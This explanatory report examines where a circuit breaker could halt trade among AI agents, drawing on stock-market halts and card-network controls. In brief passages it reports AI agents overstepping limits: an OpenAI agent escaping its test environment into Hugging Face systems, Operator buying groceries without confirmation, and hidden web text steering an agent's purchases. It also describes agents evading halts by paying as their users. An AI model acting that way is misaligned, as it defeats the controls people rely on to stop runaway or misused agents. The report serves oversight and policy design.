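# Where a circuit breaker could sit in decentralized economies of AI agents

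## How AI agents trade with one another, and what they depend on

In agent-to-agent commerce, an AI agent acting for one party buys from an AI agent acting for another. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or a digital wallet, observes the result and plans again. The card network Visa lists travel bookings, restocking, data queries and rented computing power among the things agents now pay for.

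Markets full of fast automated traders can run out of control, so stock exchanges have a circuit breaker, a standing rule that pauses trading across the whole market when prices fall too far. The rule works because nearly all share trading passes through venues that obey the same halt. AI agents have no such venue, so anyone who wanted to pause their trade would have to act on something else they need: the money, the model, the computer, the directory or the network. A chokepoint is a service that many agents depend on and whose operator can refuse to serve them. Knowing how an agent works and what happens when it buys something helps to locate the chokepoints.

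### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, and it does the planning. The harness is ordinary software that turns the model's output into an action, such as a web request or a payment, and returns the result to the model. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it. The scaffold adds features such as memory and access to particular services.

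A program that tries to book a flight, finds it full and tries another is an agent by this definition, but a chatbot that answers one question is not. The loop also makes the agent dependent on its model, which it calls whenever it needs a new plan. If it loses access to the model, it can finish its current action but do little else.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes hypothetical trades between AI agents. In one, a robot pays a nearby robot to do a job. Before accepting, the second robot buys information from a third agent about where other robots are, to judge whether the price is fair. In another, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users, and one pays the other to give way. In practice, few of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 were deliberately connecting agents to one another, even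 within a single firm.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a small company asks its agent to write a weekly note on coffee prices, but the agent lacks shipping data. Another company's agent sells that data for a few cents a query.

The buying agent first needs to find the seller. It can search an agent registry, a directory of agents and tools that others can look up and check. The registry's operator can delete the seller's entry or refuse the buyer access, but this doesn't prevent the trade if the buyer already has the seller's address.

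Next the agent makes contact through an interoperability protocol, a shared standard for messages. Two common protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects them to each other. Because a protocol is only a published set of rules, refusal at this step comes from whoever runs the servers or gateways that carry the messages, or from the seller. For example, according to LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon in March 2026, after allegations that Perplexity had entered the site without permission.

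The agent then passes the offer to its model, which compares the price with the task and returns a decision to buy or look elsewhere. Many agents use a model that runs on the computers of a model provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that sells access over the internet. The provider can reject the request or close the account. It can't do this to an agent whose owner runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model at home. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can copy.

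Payment comes next. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, describes how it works under x402, an open protocol that makes payment part of a web request:

1. The buyer's software asks the seller's server for the data.
2. The server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
3. The buyer's software repeats the request and attaches a signed authorization to pay.
4. A company called a facilitator verifies the authorization and submits the payment to a blockchain, covering the network's fee.

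Payment is nearly always in USDC, a stablecoin, meaning a blockchain token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, in this case one dollar. The facilitator can refuse to relay the payment, and the issuer can block the buyer's address. If the agent paid by card instead, the card network or the bank could decline the payment. Other new standards cover other parts of the transaction. Google's AP2 provides a way to verify that a user authorized the purchase, OpenAI and Stripe's ACP connects AI assistants to merchants, and MPP, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, carries payments between machines.

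Finally, the seller's server releases the data. Both agents run on computers that their owners often rent from a cloud host, which can suspend either customer at any step of the trade. Their internet providers can do the same.

An agent can do without some of these parties much more easily than others. It can skip the registry, and if it runs an open-weight model on its owner's machine, it needs neither a model provider nor a cloud host. It cannot easily skip payment unless the seller gives the service away, but it may have a choice of payment rails, which are systems that move money between parties.

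### Purchases for people and payments between programs

The coffee-data purchase is an example of what Visa and the analytics firm Artemis call micro commerce, in which one piece of software makes small, frequent payments to another. Each payment is often for a single query or a slice of computing time, and usually for well under a dollar. A fixed card fee can exceed the price of such a purchase, which is why stablecoins are used for some of these payments. In macro commerce, by contrast, an agent buys something such as a flight or a subscription for a person. These payments are about the size of ordinary online purchases, and the existing card system handles them well.

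Agents' purchases on behalf of people are growing quickly from a very low base. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*, reports an estimate from Ndidi Oteh, who heads Accenture's marketing and commerce arm, that agents made fewer than 1% of US purchases over Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026. The payments company Adyen put the figure at under 0.5% of what it processed over those days. Stripe, another processor, recorded $20 million in orders from agents, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. A year earlier, it handled $40 billion in total over the same weekend, about 2,000 times as much. Oteh expects agents to reach about 10% by the next Cyber Monday, though this was a guess made at a conference. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count by the fraud-prevention company Forter, shows agents placing 197 times as many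 orders as in the 2025 peak season, at an average of $218 each.

AI agents still send each other very little money. Hodge estimates that they move about $5,000 to $11,000 a month over x402, the most widely used of the new payment protocols.

Even consumer purchases by agents are mostly not agent-to-agent in the strict sense. On Forter's network, 80% of agents' orders in the week of Black Friday went through the store's own web pages, where the agent browses and fills in forms as a shopper would. Only 20% used a protocol that gives the agent direct access to the store's checkout. A market in which agents set terms with each other therefore barely exists yet, and the case for a circuit breaker rests mainly on what such a market could become.

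Forter's figures also show how quickly the route of a purchase can change. In the week of September 7, agents placed 85% of their orders through checkout protocols and the rest through store pages. Later that month Forter first detected Muse, a personal agent from Meta that shops through store pages, and by late November Muse was placing 53% of agents' orders. A halt at the checkout protocols would have stopped most agent purchases in early September but only a fifth of them eleven weeks later. The figures cover only Forter's merchants, so the shares may not hold elsewhere.

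### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A kill switch stops one agent, account or product, usually because somebody decides to stop it, as when a bank blocks a stolen card. A circuit breaker acts on a whole market, trips automatically when a measurement reaches a threshold, and is designed to be temporary.

Papers use the term "circuit breaker" in different ways. Reid and colleagues recommend "agent-level circuit breakers", meaning hard limits on how often an agent may act, how much it may consume and how often it may call a tool. These limits are automatic, but each covers only one agent or one group working on a single task. They would catch an agent stuck in a loop and buying the same dataset ten thousand times, but could easily miss ten thousand agents that each buy it once in the same second, because each agent is within its limit.

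A market-wide circuit breaker is desirable because many agents can act in the same way at once. Many run on the same few models, which Reid and colleagues call model monoculture, and agents that share a model, a training history or a prompt tend to share its blind spots and errors. Agents can also make the same decision at the same moment without any contact, because they read the same signal, and their actions may then affect that signal. For example, a reputation service might wrongly mark down a large seller of data. Thousands of buying agents would leave for a rival, the rival's price would jump, and other agents would take the jump as evidence of a shortage and start to stockpile. Each agent would have acted sensibly given what it could see, so there would be no faulty agent to switch off.

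Tomašev and colleagues point out that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, which will often rule out human oversight in real time. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that researchers widely attribute to automated trading programs reacting to one another. Those programs were far simpler than today's agents. Payment controls built for human shoppers do not help much. Hodge notes that under x402 nobody reviews a payment between the agent's signature and the settlement, and that the payments are too small to trip limits on value but numerous enough to trip nearly every limit on count.

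It is unclear how far the comparison with the stock market holds. Shares in a company have one public price that every trader watches, whereas agents buy hotel rooms, paper towels and database queries, and a panic in one of these markets need not spread to the others. Trouble would spread widely only if the agents had something in common, such as a reputation score, the price of computing power or a flaw in a popular model. An exchange can tie its halt to a share index, but agents trading across the open internet produce no such number, and according to Reid and colleagues, the infrastructure for monitoring whole populations of them does not exist. Without such a measure, a circuit breaker would be a large kill switch that a person has to decide when to use.

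### Five questions about any chokepoint

Whether a circuit breaker could work at a particular chokepoint depends on how much trade it would reach, how fast it would act, how much trade would get around it, how much collateral damage it would cause, and who has authority over it. Suppose, for example, that Meta had paused all purchases by Muse in the week of Black Friday.

Reach is the share of activity that closing the chokepoint would stop, and it depends on which market one is trying to halt. By Forter's numbers, the pause would have stopped a little over half of agents' orders from online stores. It would have stopped almost none of the sub-dollar payments between programs.

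Speed here means the time from the first sign of trouble to the last purchase that gets through. It matters more than in ordinary retail because purchases made before the halt may be permanent. Visa warns that when agents pay other agents in a chain, there is no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong. If Meta's staff had taken an hour to agree on the pause, the purchases made in that hour would have stood.

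Leakage is activity that continues despite a halt or moves elsewhere. Some Muse users would have switched to Grok (19% of orders) or ChatGPT (18%), the next two agents in Forter's count, and others would have bought directly from the store's website. Switching agents might undermine the halt if the rival agents had the same fault, but buying directly would not, because the halt is meant to stop runaway software rather than shopping.

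Collateral damage is harm to people and activity that were not part of the problem. Agents' travel orders on Forter's network average $509, and a traveller whose booking stalls halfway may lose the fare. Chokepoints that serve many purposes cause more collateral damage. For example, a cloud host that cut off a whole data centre to stop some shopping agents would take down everything else running there.

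Authority covers both the power to stop and to restart. Meta can pause its own product, but nobody has an obvious right to make Meta, xAI and OpenAI pause theirs together. Reid and colleagues count the lack of a central party able to enforce a shutdown across deployments as a separate risk. A stock market halt comes with rules for reopening, but a blocked agent, account or blockchain address stays blocked until somebody decides otherwise, and the person with the power to block it may have little reason to lift the block quickly.

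## Stock market halts and the exchanges that enforce them

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force concluded that markets in a crash stop anyway, through chaos and system failure, and that planning the stop in advance is far better. US exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers in 1988, and the present version dates from 2012.

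### The market-wide halt

All US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% stops trading for another 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies after 3:25 p.m., because the market closes at 4:00. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

The stock exchanges and FINRA, which supervises US brokers, describe how a market-wide halt works in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The index's publisher sends out a new value every second. A central data processor compares each value with the three thresholds and alerts the market when the index crosses one. The exchange that lists each share then sends a halt message for it. After 15 minutes, the listing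 exchange holds an auction to find a new opening price, and the other venues resume trading after that auction.

Brokers also trade shares away from the exchanges, and FINRA's *6120. Trading Halts* requires FINRA to stop this trading in a share whenever the listing exchange declares a regulatory halt. Options exchanges have their own rules for halting when shares halt. A trader cannot sell the share anywhere in the regulated US market during the halt.

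### Pauses in one share or one contract

A single share's price can collapse while the index barely moves. The exchanges deal with this through a joint *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility*, which sets a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $100 and the band is 5%, no venue may trade the share below $95 or above $105. If the lowest asking price drops to $95, buyers have 15 seconds to take everything on offer there. If they don't, the listing exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. The plan binds both the exchanges and the trading systems that brokers run.

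These bands replaced a simpler rule from June 2010. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that the rule stopped trading in any share for five minutes after a 10% move. Regulators introduced it because of the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow was down about 9% by 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. The market-wide halt was not triggered, since its lowest threshold was then 10% and did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

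One contract did pause, the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract whose price follows the index and which trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of CME's parent company, explained the pause to Congress five days later in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010). Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level and set off another. CME's software pauses the E-mini when such a chain would move the price more than six points. At 2:45:28, after a drop of 12.75 points in about half a second, the software stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel most kinds of order. In the three minutes after trading resumed, the price rose from about 1,056 to 1,097, or almost 4%.

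This is the best-known case for very short pauses, but the pause may not fully explain the recovery. Duffy was speaking for the exchange that ran it, and by his own timeline, several firms had started buying again at about the time it began. Regulators' data in FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee* show that after the market reopened, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting to trade than before. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of the joint advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

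Many individual shares kept falling for minutes after the futures had turned, and a few traded at one cent. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had slowed its own trading in shares that were dropping fast, but its competitors did not have to do the same. Duffy argued that orders moved to venues with fewer buyers, which made the falls worse. The futures and securities regulators (CFTC and SEC) treated this as only a hypothesis in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), and noted the opposite view, that the slowdown had drawn in buyers. Their final report did not treat the slowdown as a main cause. Even so, the new rules for single shares applied to every venue at once.

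### August 2015: a missed halt and a thousand pauses

On the morning of August 24, 2015, US shares fell far enough to trigger the market-wide halt, but it did not trigger because the official S&P 500 index understated the fall. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the SEC staff's summary of that day, reports that the index fell only 5.2%, while the largest fund tracking it fell 7.8% and the shares in that fund were down 8% at their latest traded prices. The index's publisher took each share's price from the exchange that listed it, and by 9:35 NYSE had opened just 38% of its S&P 500 companies. The others were still in the index at Friday's closing prices. The index's publisher has since switched to prices from all venues.

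The price bands on single securities triggered 1,278 pauses. According to the SEC figures in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of them hit just 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that trade like shares. Trading firms normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this with confidence when the fund is paused or many of its holdings have yet to open. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said some of the products had traded far below the value of their assets, as Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* reports.

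The late opening at NYSE does not explain everything. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, although Nasdaq's shares had opened on time, and 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause. Some of the pauses were avoidable. The exchanges later changed the reference price used to set some of the price bands and reported 75% fewer unnecessary halts, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Stock Exchanges Propose Fix to Prevent Another Wild Session* (2016).

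Agents that resell what they buy could have a similar problem. If a halt stopped an agent's suppliers but not its customers, the agent would have to quote prices without knowing its costs.

### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide halt in its present form has triggered on four days, all in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. The figures come from the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, and the percentages are changes in the S&P 500 from the previous close.

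| Date | 7% threshold crossed | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halts covered more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 series of options. Before each halt, NYSE opened a conference call with the other exchanges, the regulators and the clearing houses, and kept it open until all trading had resumed. Every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

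A small amount of trading continued during the halts. CME does not subscribe to the data feed that carries the halt message, so its staff stopped trading in stock index futures by hand when they heard the news on the call, about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts traded before they did so, and those trades stood. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades reported after the halts began. Most agent-to-agent payments can't be cancelled in this way.

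The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its main evidence is that prices fluctuated less from second to second soon after each reopening. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global trade body, reached a similar conclusion in its paper *Circuit breakers and market quality*. Investment Executive notes that, in the same research, the gap between buying and selling prices widened after the halts, which makes trading more expensive.

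Both studies come from the industry that runs the halts, and neither can show what would have happened without them. The index fell further after each of the four halts. The pandemic was a real reason for shares to be worth less, and a pause could only slow the adjustment, so the further falls don't mean the halts failed. But they do raise the question, which finance professor Hui Chen put to MIT Sloan, of whether it was necessary to stop the market so often during "a major fundamental shock".

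### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China's stock market introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall triggered the first halt, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The breaker triggered on January 4 and January 7, two of its first four trading days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined both days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and found that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustment, and added to volatility and speculation.

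A likely cause is the magnet effect, in which the price moves towards a threshold because traders expect a halt there. For example, suppose a trader has borrowed money to buy shares, and the market is down 4% when trading will stop at 5%. She can't sell during the halt, and if prices reopen much lower she may be unable to repay her loan. She does better to sell now, even at a poor price. Other traders reason the same way, and their selling triggers the halt.

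Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) give the fullest theoretical treatment in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, which models a market where investors know that a halt may come. In the model, as the price nears the threshold, volatility rises sharply, trading surges and large falls become more likely. Chen and colleagues report that market data support these predictions. An earlier version of the paper (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) had already shown that merely having a circuit breaker makes the market more likely to reach the trigger price.

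According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt's effect on investors' welfare depends on why they trade. A halt harms investors when it stops them from passing on risks they can't bear, but it can be useful when it interrupts irrational speculation. Another argument for halts draws on bank runs, in which each depositor withdraws because others might. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, point out that share prices can spiral down in the same way and that circuit breakers are the standard tool against this, though they consider them poorly understood.

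The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group looked for a magnet effect in March 2020 and rejected it for the 7% and 13% thresholds. The S&P 500 fell 6.07% on March 11 before rebounding, and on March 16 it fell 12.18% but did not reach 13%. On the other three days when it passed 7%, it bottomed out at levels unrelated to either threshold. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which the index has never approached under these rules.

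The evidence against a magnet effect, in which fear of a halt speeds up the fall towards it, is weaker than it looks. Such an effect would make a halt more likely but not certain, so two near misses are little evidence against it. Where prices settled after a halt doesn't show whether fear of the halt sped up the fall beforehand. On March 16, the index crossed the 7% threshold one second after the market opened, so share traders had no time to rush to sell before the halt. Chen and colleagues have the stronger case that the effect exists because they tested how prices behave as they approach the threshold.

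The effect of a circuit breaker probably depends on where its thresholds are set. The original US thresholds were set in points on the Dow, so each came to represent a smaller percentage fall as share prices rose. On October 27, 1997, a fall of 350 points, by then only 4.54%, stopped trading for half an hour. After the market reopened, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and hit the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff pointed out that the Dow had fallen by 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945. The industry concluded that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have encouraged people to sell.

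China's rule had all of these faults 18 years later. When the market reopened after falling 5%, traders knew that a further drop of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next trading day. Under the current American rule, the next threshold after 7% is six points lower and triggers only another 15-minute pause, so traders have much less reason to rush to sell.

It might also help to trigger a halt based on how volatile the price is instead of how far it has fallen. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* derives the magnet effect mathematically and finds that this kind of trigger weakens it. Traders then have no fixed price to race towards. This could suit AI agents, which can read a published rule and act on it within milliseconds.

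### One rule for many venues

Stock market halts can work across many trading venues, provided that one rule binds them all. An older text of the price-band plan lists twelve exchanges, several of them under common ownership, and brokers also run their own venues. The same share trades on many of these at once. When NYSE alone slowed trading in 2010, the other venues carried on. In March 2020 a single rule covered all of them, and they stopped together.

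That rule has legal force. Each exchange must follow the price-band plan and make its members follow it, and a new exchange has to sign the plan before it can take part. The duty to halt matters more than the technology, as the futures market shows. CME, a futures exchange, has a different regulator and learned of the 2020 halts by telephone, yet it stopped trading within about a minute each time because its own rules required it to.

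Exchanges also know who their members are. In 2010 CME had more than 10,000 automated trading systems on its register, and Duffy told Congress that its staff could watch them in real time. An exchange can halt trading without this information by no longer matching orders, but it needs the information to find a firm that caused trouble and to make sure that firms can cope with a halt. The Working Group recommended that the most important trading firms take part in at least one test a year of receiving the halt message and sending orders afterwards.

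The trigger is more fragile because it depends on everyone accepting one number, the S&P 500, as the measure of the market. In August 2015 that number was wrong for about twelve minutes, and in 2021 the Working Group still called its calculation a single point of failure. The publisher runs the calculation in three cities, but no outside body kept an independent backup. The publisher has promised to set one up.

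Reopening needs as much planning as stopping. The auction gathers orders before anyone trades, so the first price reflects many buyers and sellers. Since October 2020, stock index futures have also resumed five minutes before shares, to give traders an early idea of what prices should be. In November 2025, a technical failure caused an unplanned stop at CME. In the first hour of daytime trading afterwards, corn prices moved a little over five times as much as on the previous ten trading days, according to Oklahoma Farm Report's *What happened when the CME went down* (2025). The comparison is rough because it was the day after Thanksgiving, when many traders are away.

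The large number of shops, payment companies and model providers serving AI agents therefore does not rule out a circuit breaker, and some proposals would bind several of them to one halt. Enforcing the halt is the harder problem. A stock exchange needs the SEC's approval to operate and would risk losing it by ignoring a halt. But anyone with a server can sell data to an agent without permission, and could keep selling while others close.

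## Card networks and banks as the place to stop agent purchases

A seller that ignored a halt would still want payment. If the buyer uses a card, several companies handle the payment before it reaches the seller, and any of them can refuse it.

### How a card payment is approved

Suppose an agent orders a pair of headphones for $40 with its user's Visa card.

1. The shop sends the card details and the amount to its acquirer, the bank or payment company that handles its card sales.
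2. The acquirer passes the request to the card network, in this case Visa.
3. The network forwards it to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card.
4. The issuer checks the account, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines. Its answer returns by the same route, usually within a few seconds.

The shop can turn the agent away before the card payment begins. After that, the acquirer can reject the request or drop the shop as a client, the network can reject a card number it no longer accepts, and the issuer can decline the payment or block the card. Approval only reserves the money, which moves between the banks later, and the customer can dispute the charge for some time afterwards. Purchases made in the minutes before a halt are therefore easier to undo on a card than on x402, which has no such dispute process.

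The card payment system was built around two kinds of payment. In one, the customer is present and approves the purchase. In the other, a merchant charges a stored card under an earlier agreement, as with a subscription. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a guide from the law firm FBT Gibbons, points out that an agent's purchase fits neither. The customer may have given the instruction weeks earlier, and the agent may pick a shop the customer has never used.

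### What the agent schemes add

Card networks identify agents with a special kind of token, a substitute card number that works only in a particular setting. Phone wallets already use tokens, so a customer who loses a phone can cancel the number on it and keep the card. An agent token links one customer's card to one agent, so the bank can see that an agent is paying and can cut it off without cutting off the customer.

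Mastercard introduced Agentic Tokens in April 2025 as part of its Agent Pay programme (Mastercard, 2025). Under Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework*, the network registers and verifies each agent before it can pay. Mastercard planned to offer Agent Pay to all its US cardholders by the 2025 holidays, according to PaymentsJournal's *Mastercard Upgrades Agentic Commerce Platform Ahead of the Holidays*. By 2026, 99% of issuers could support the tokens, but The Paypers' *[MPE 2026] Strategic talks* describes actual use as first transactions and regional pilots. In November, PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported a broad partnership with OpenAI.

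Visa's equivalent is Intelligent Commerce. The customer enrols a card and approves an instruction. When the agent is ready to buy, it requests payment details from Visa, which checks the agent's digital signature against a registry before releasing them. A companion standard, the Trusted Agent Protocol, lets shops make a similar check. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that the shop, or a company that handles its web traffic, compares the signature with Visa's list of approved agents.

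FBT Gibbons found that since April 2026 Visa's public rulebook has required agent payments to use these tokens and identity checks, while Mastercard's public rules for processing transactions did not mention agents. Visa's scheme is also new. In April it described a programme that lets banks test agent payments with live cards and real shops. In June Visa (2026) announced its own partnership with OpenAI, a directory of verified agents and merchants, and tokens that carry more detail about who is paying.

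Google's AP2 proves the user's permission with two signed records, one of what the user asked for (the Intent Mandate) and one of the basket the agent put together (the Cart Mandate). If hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into buying something else, the two should no longer match. A mismatch gives a shop or bank grounds to refuse the payment, but AP2 is a published standard and cannot block payments itself. In spring 2026, Visa still counted it among several overlapping standards taking shape.

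All these schemes also let the user set limits. In Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, Ed McLaughlin, Mastercard's president, says the aim is for a person to remain able to refuse whatever a rogue agent attempts. These controls work for one large purchase, but they would do little in a market-wide panic in which every agent stays within its budget.

### One card, one platform or every agent

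Banks can already suspend the tokens on a single card. In an example from Mastercard's *Token Life Cycle Management*, a customer loses a phone, and a bank employee looks up the tokens attached to the customer's card, suspends the one for that phone, and restores it if the phone turns up. SoFi Tech Solutions' *Token Lifecycle Management*, a guide for card companies, has them suspend tokens one at a time. A Visa spokesperson told Digital Transactions that customers can also revoke an agent's access whenever they like.

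Cutting off a whole agent platform looks technically simple. Each company that connects its agent directly to Visa gets its own identification number, and Visa could stop releasing payment details to that number. Smaller companies may connect through an intermediary and share its number, so blocking the intermediary would cut off all of them. Each request also carries a code for the relationship behind it, which might allow a narrower block.

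A halt on every agent token also looks feasible. Visa's system requires the label "AI_AGENT" when an intermediary registers an agent company, and a network could presumably refuse everything with such a label. It would also have to refuse at the authorization stage, because some agents would already have collected their payment details. Visa's developer guide explains how to enrol an agent, but it gives no procedure for suspending one, let alone all of them. It also doesn't specify what threshold would trigger a halt or who would call it.

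Mastercard's general rulebook (2025) applies to its customers, meaning the banks and other firms licensed to use its network. Mastercard may limit, suspend or terminate a customer that breaks its standards, and may also terminate one if it believes that keeping it would harm Mastercard's reputation. If Mastercard alone judges an event serious enough, it can depart from its normal procedures for applying the standards, with no appeal. But suspending a bank because of the agents that use its cards would also stop the bank's human customers from paying with theirs.

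The network's rules might prevent an issuer from acting alone. Visa does not let issuers block every transaction from a location or type of merchant, but it makes exceptions for local regulation and, with its permission, for temporary blocks against an immediate fraud threat. The rule does not mention agents, but the fraud exception is an existing example of a short, authorized block on a whole class of payments.

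Even a complete halt at Visa would leave Mastercard open. An agent refused on one card may try another. Card networks would need a joint rule, like the one that binds the stock exchanges, and a measure of trouble to trigger the halt.

### Denton's case for financial access

Peter Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments division, thinks access to money may become one of the most effective ways to control AI agents. He argued this in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on a blog where the Bank's staff give their own views.

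Denton argues that payments are much like the advanced computer chips that governments often look to when they want to supervise the training of powerful AI models. Governments can count and detect chips, deny them to a buyer, and deal with only a few suppliers. Payments also come in measurable amounts, and most pass through a small number of banks and networks that can observe and block them, as they already do to enforce sanctions and laws against money laundering. An authority can also restore an agent's access if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared.

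He proposes a financial system with two tiers, which would leave people's own payments alone and put agents under extra rules. He lists five possible tools:

1. compulsory registration of wallets that agents control;
2. tighter management of the interfaces through which software reaches payment services;
3. restrictions on what an agent's wallet may pay for, or caps on the value or number of its payments;
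4. a system for flagging unusual payments by agents and passing them up for review;
5. powers, set up in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

The card networks have since built commercial versions of the first and third. The fifth comes closest to a circuit breaker, and would give somebody the authority that the networks' documents do not assign. Denton suggests that a central bank could hold such powers where financial stability is at risk, or that governments could create a new authority for AI agents. He does not define high risk, so his proposal lacks a trigger.

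His claim that payments are concentrated has held up fairly well for consumer purchases. Visa accepts payments that begin in several rival agent protocols, so purchases made through different protocols can still end up on the same network. He goes too far in suggesting that agents without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale. Umoh recalls that in July 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Blocking a card would not prevent that sort of harm. The objection matters less for a halt on trade, because a purchase needs a payment.

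Denton accepts that agents could use cryptocurrency to get around banks. But he argues that most trade in work and goods still happens in the regulated system, so an agent that earns or holds crypto will usually need to convert it, and regulators can watch the places where that happens. He also expects crypto to develop chokepoints, such as large exchanges and the companies that issue stablecoins, which can already freeze tokens.

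The reply is weakest for payments between programs. An agent that earns stablecoins by selling data and spends them on computing power may have no reason to convert them. Most such payments are also too small for ordinary card fees. Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines in June 2026, which handles payments of a fraction of a cent and can settle them by card, bank account or stablecoin. If it is widely adopted, a card network could have some control over payments that aren't made by card, but sellers can still accept stablecoins without going through Mastercard.

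### Agents that pay as people

An agent can also avoid the new controls by paying as its user. It logs in to a shop where the user has an account and pays with the card stored there. To the bank, the purchase looks like one by a regular customer at a familiar shop. The purchase uses no agent token, so a halt on agent tokens would not affect it.

Denton mentions an agent that spent money without permission. Operator, an early OpenAI agent, bought a Washington Post journalist a dozen eggs for $31, including a tip and a priority delivery fee, without asking him to confirm. A bank would have had little reason to stop the payment, since people often buy overpriced groceries.

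It is hard to tell how common such payments are. Forter found that 80% of agents' orders around Black Friday went through shops' ordinary web pages, but some of those orders may have carried a token, because Visa's scheme lets an agent type its payment details into a shop's guest checkout as a person would type a card number. The reach of a halt would depend on the share of agent purchases that carry a token, and neither Visa nor Mastercard gives that share in its announcements.

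Banks have another way to catch agents, a check called 3-D Secure that the card issuer runs on many online purchases. It weighs up to 150 details about the buyer's device and behaviour. An agent running in a data centre looks suspicious because it connects from an unusual address and has no typing rhythm. The bank then asks for extra proof, such as a code sent by text message. According to FBT Gibbons, the agent cannot supply it and the purchase fails.

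The check that banks apply blocks some agents by accident, but it would make a poor circuit breaker. Banks differ in how strictly they apply it, and it stops legitimate agents along with faulty ones. It is also easier to pass than FBT Gibbons suggests. An agent working in the user's browser on the user's laptop shows fewer of the warning signs, and one with access to the user's messages can read the verification code.

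Visa's rule that agents must use tokens helps only if someone detects agents that don't. A halt that stopped registered agents while unregistered ones kept buying could make this problem worse by giving companies a reason not to register. The networks offer reasons to register, such as fewer mistaken refusals. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard also wants tokens to preserve customers' choice of card and the rewards that come with it. Those benefits apply to every purchase and a halt would be rare, so most large shopping platforms would probably still register, and agents whose owners expect trouble are the most likely to stay unregistered.

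### Russia's cards in March 2022

Visa and Mastercard have cut off a whole country. On March 5, 2022, nine days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, both announced that they were suspending their Russian operations. Visa said it would work with its clients to end transactions over the following days, and the cut-off took effect on March 10, giving cardholders about five days' notice.

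Cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad and on foreign websites, and cards from foreign banks stopped working in Russia. But people inside Russia could still pay with the Visa and Mastercard cards they already had. Since 2015, a national system controlled by Russia's central bank had processed all domestic card payments, including those made with Visa and Mastercard cards. The two American networks no longer handled these payments, so they could not refuse them.

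Russia had built that system because of an earlier cut-off. In March 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks to comply with American sanctions. The government then created a domestic processor, which was ready long before the much larger suspension in 2022. Denton's case for payments as a chokepoint depends on payments staying concentrated, but using the chokepoint gives those it hurts a reason to build a way around it. A 15-minute halt would give them much less reason to do so than an open-ended suspension, especially if everyone knew in advance when it would end.

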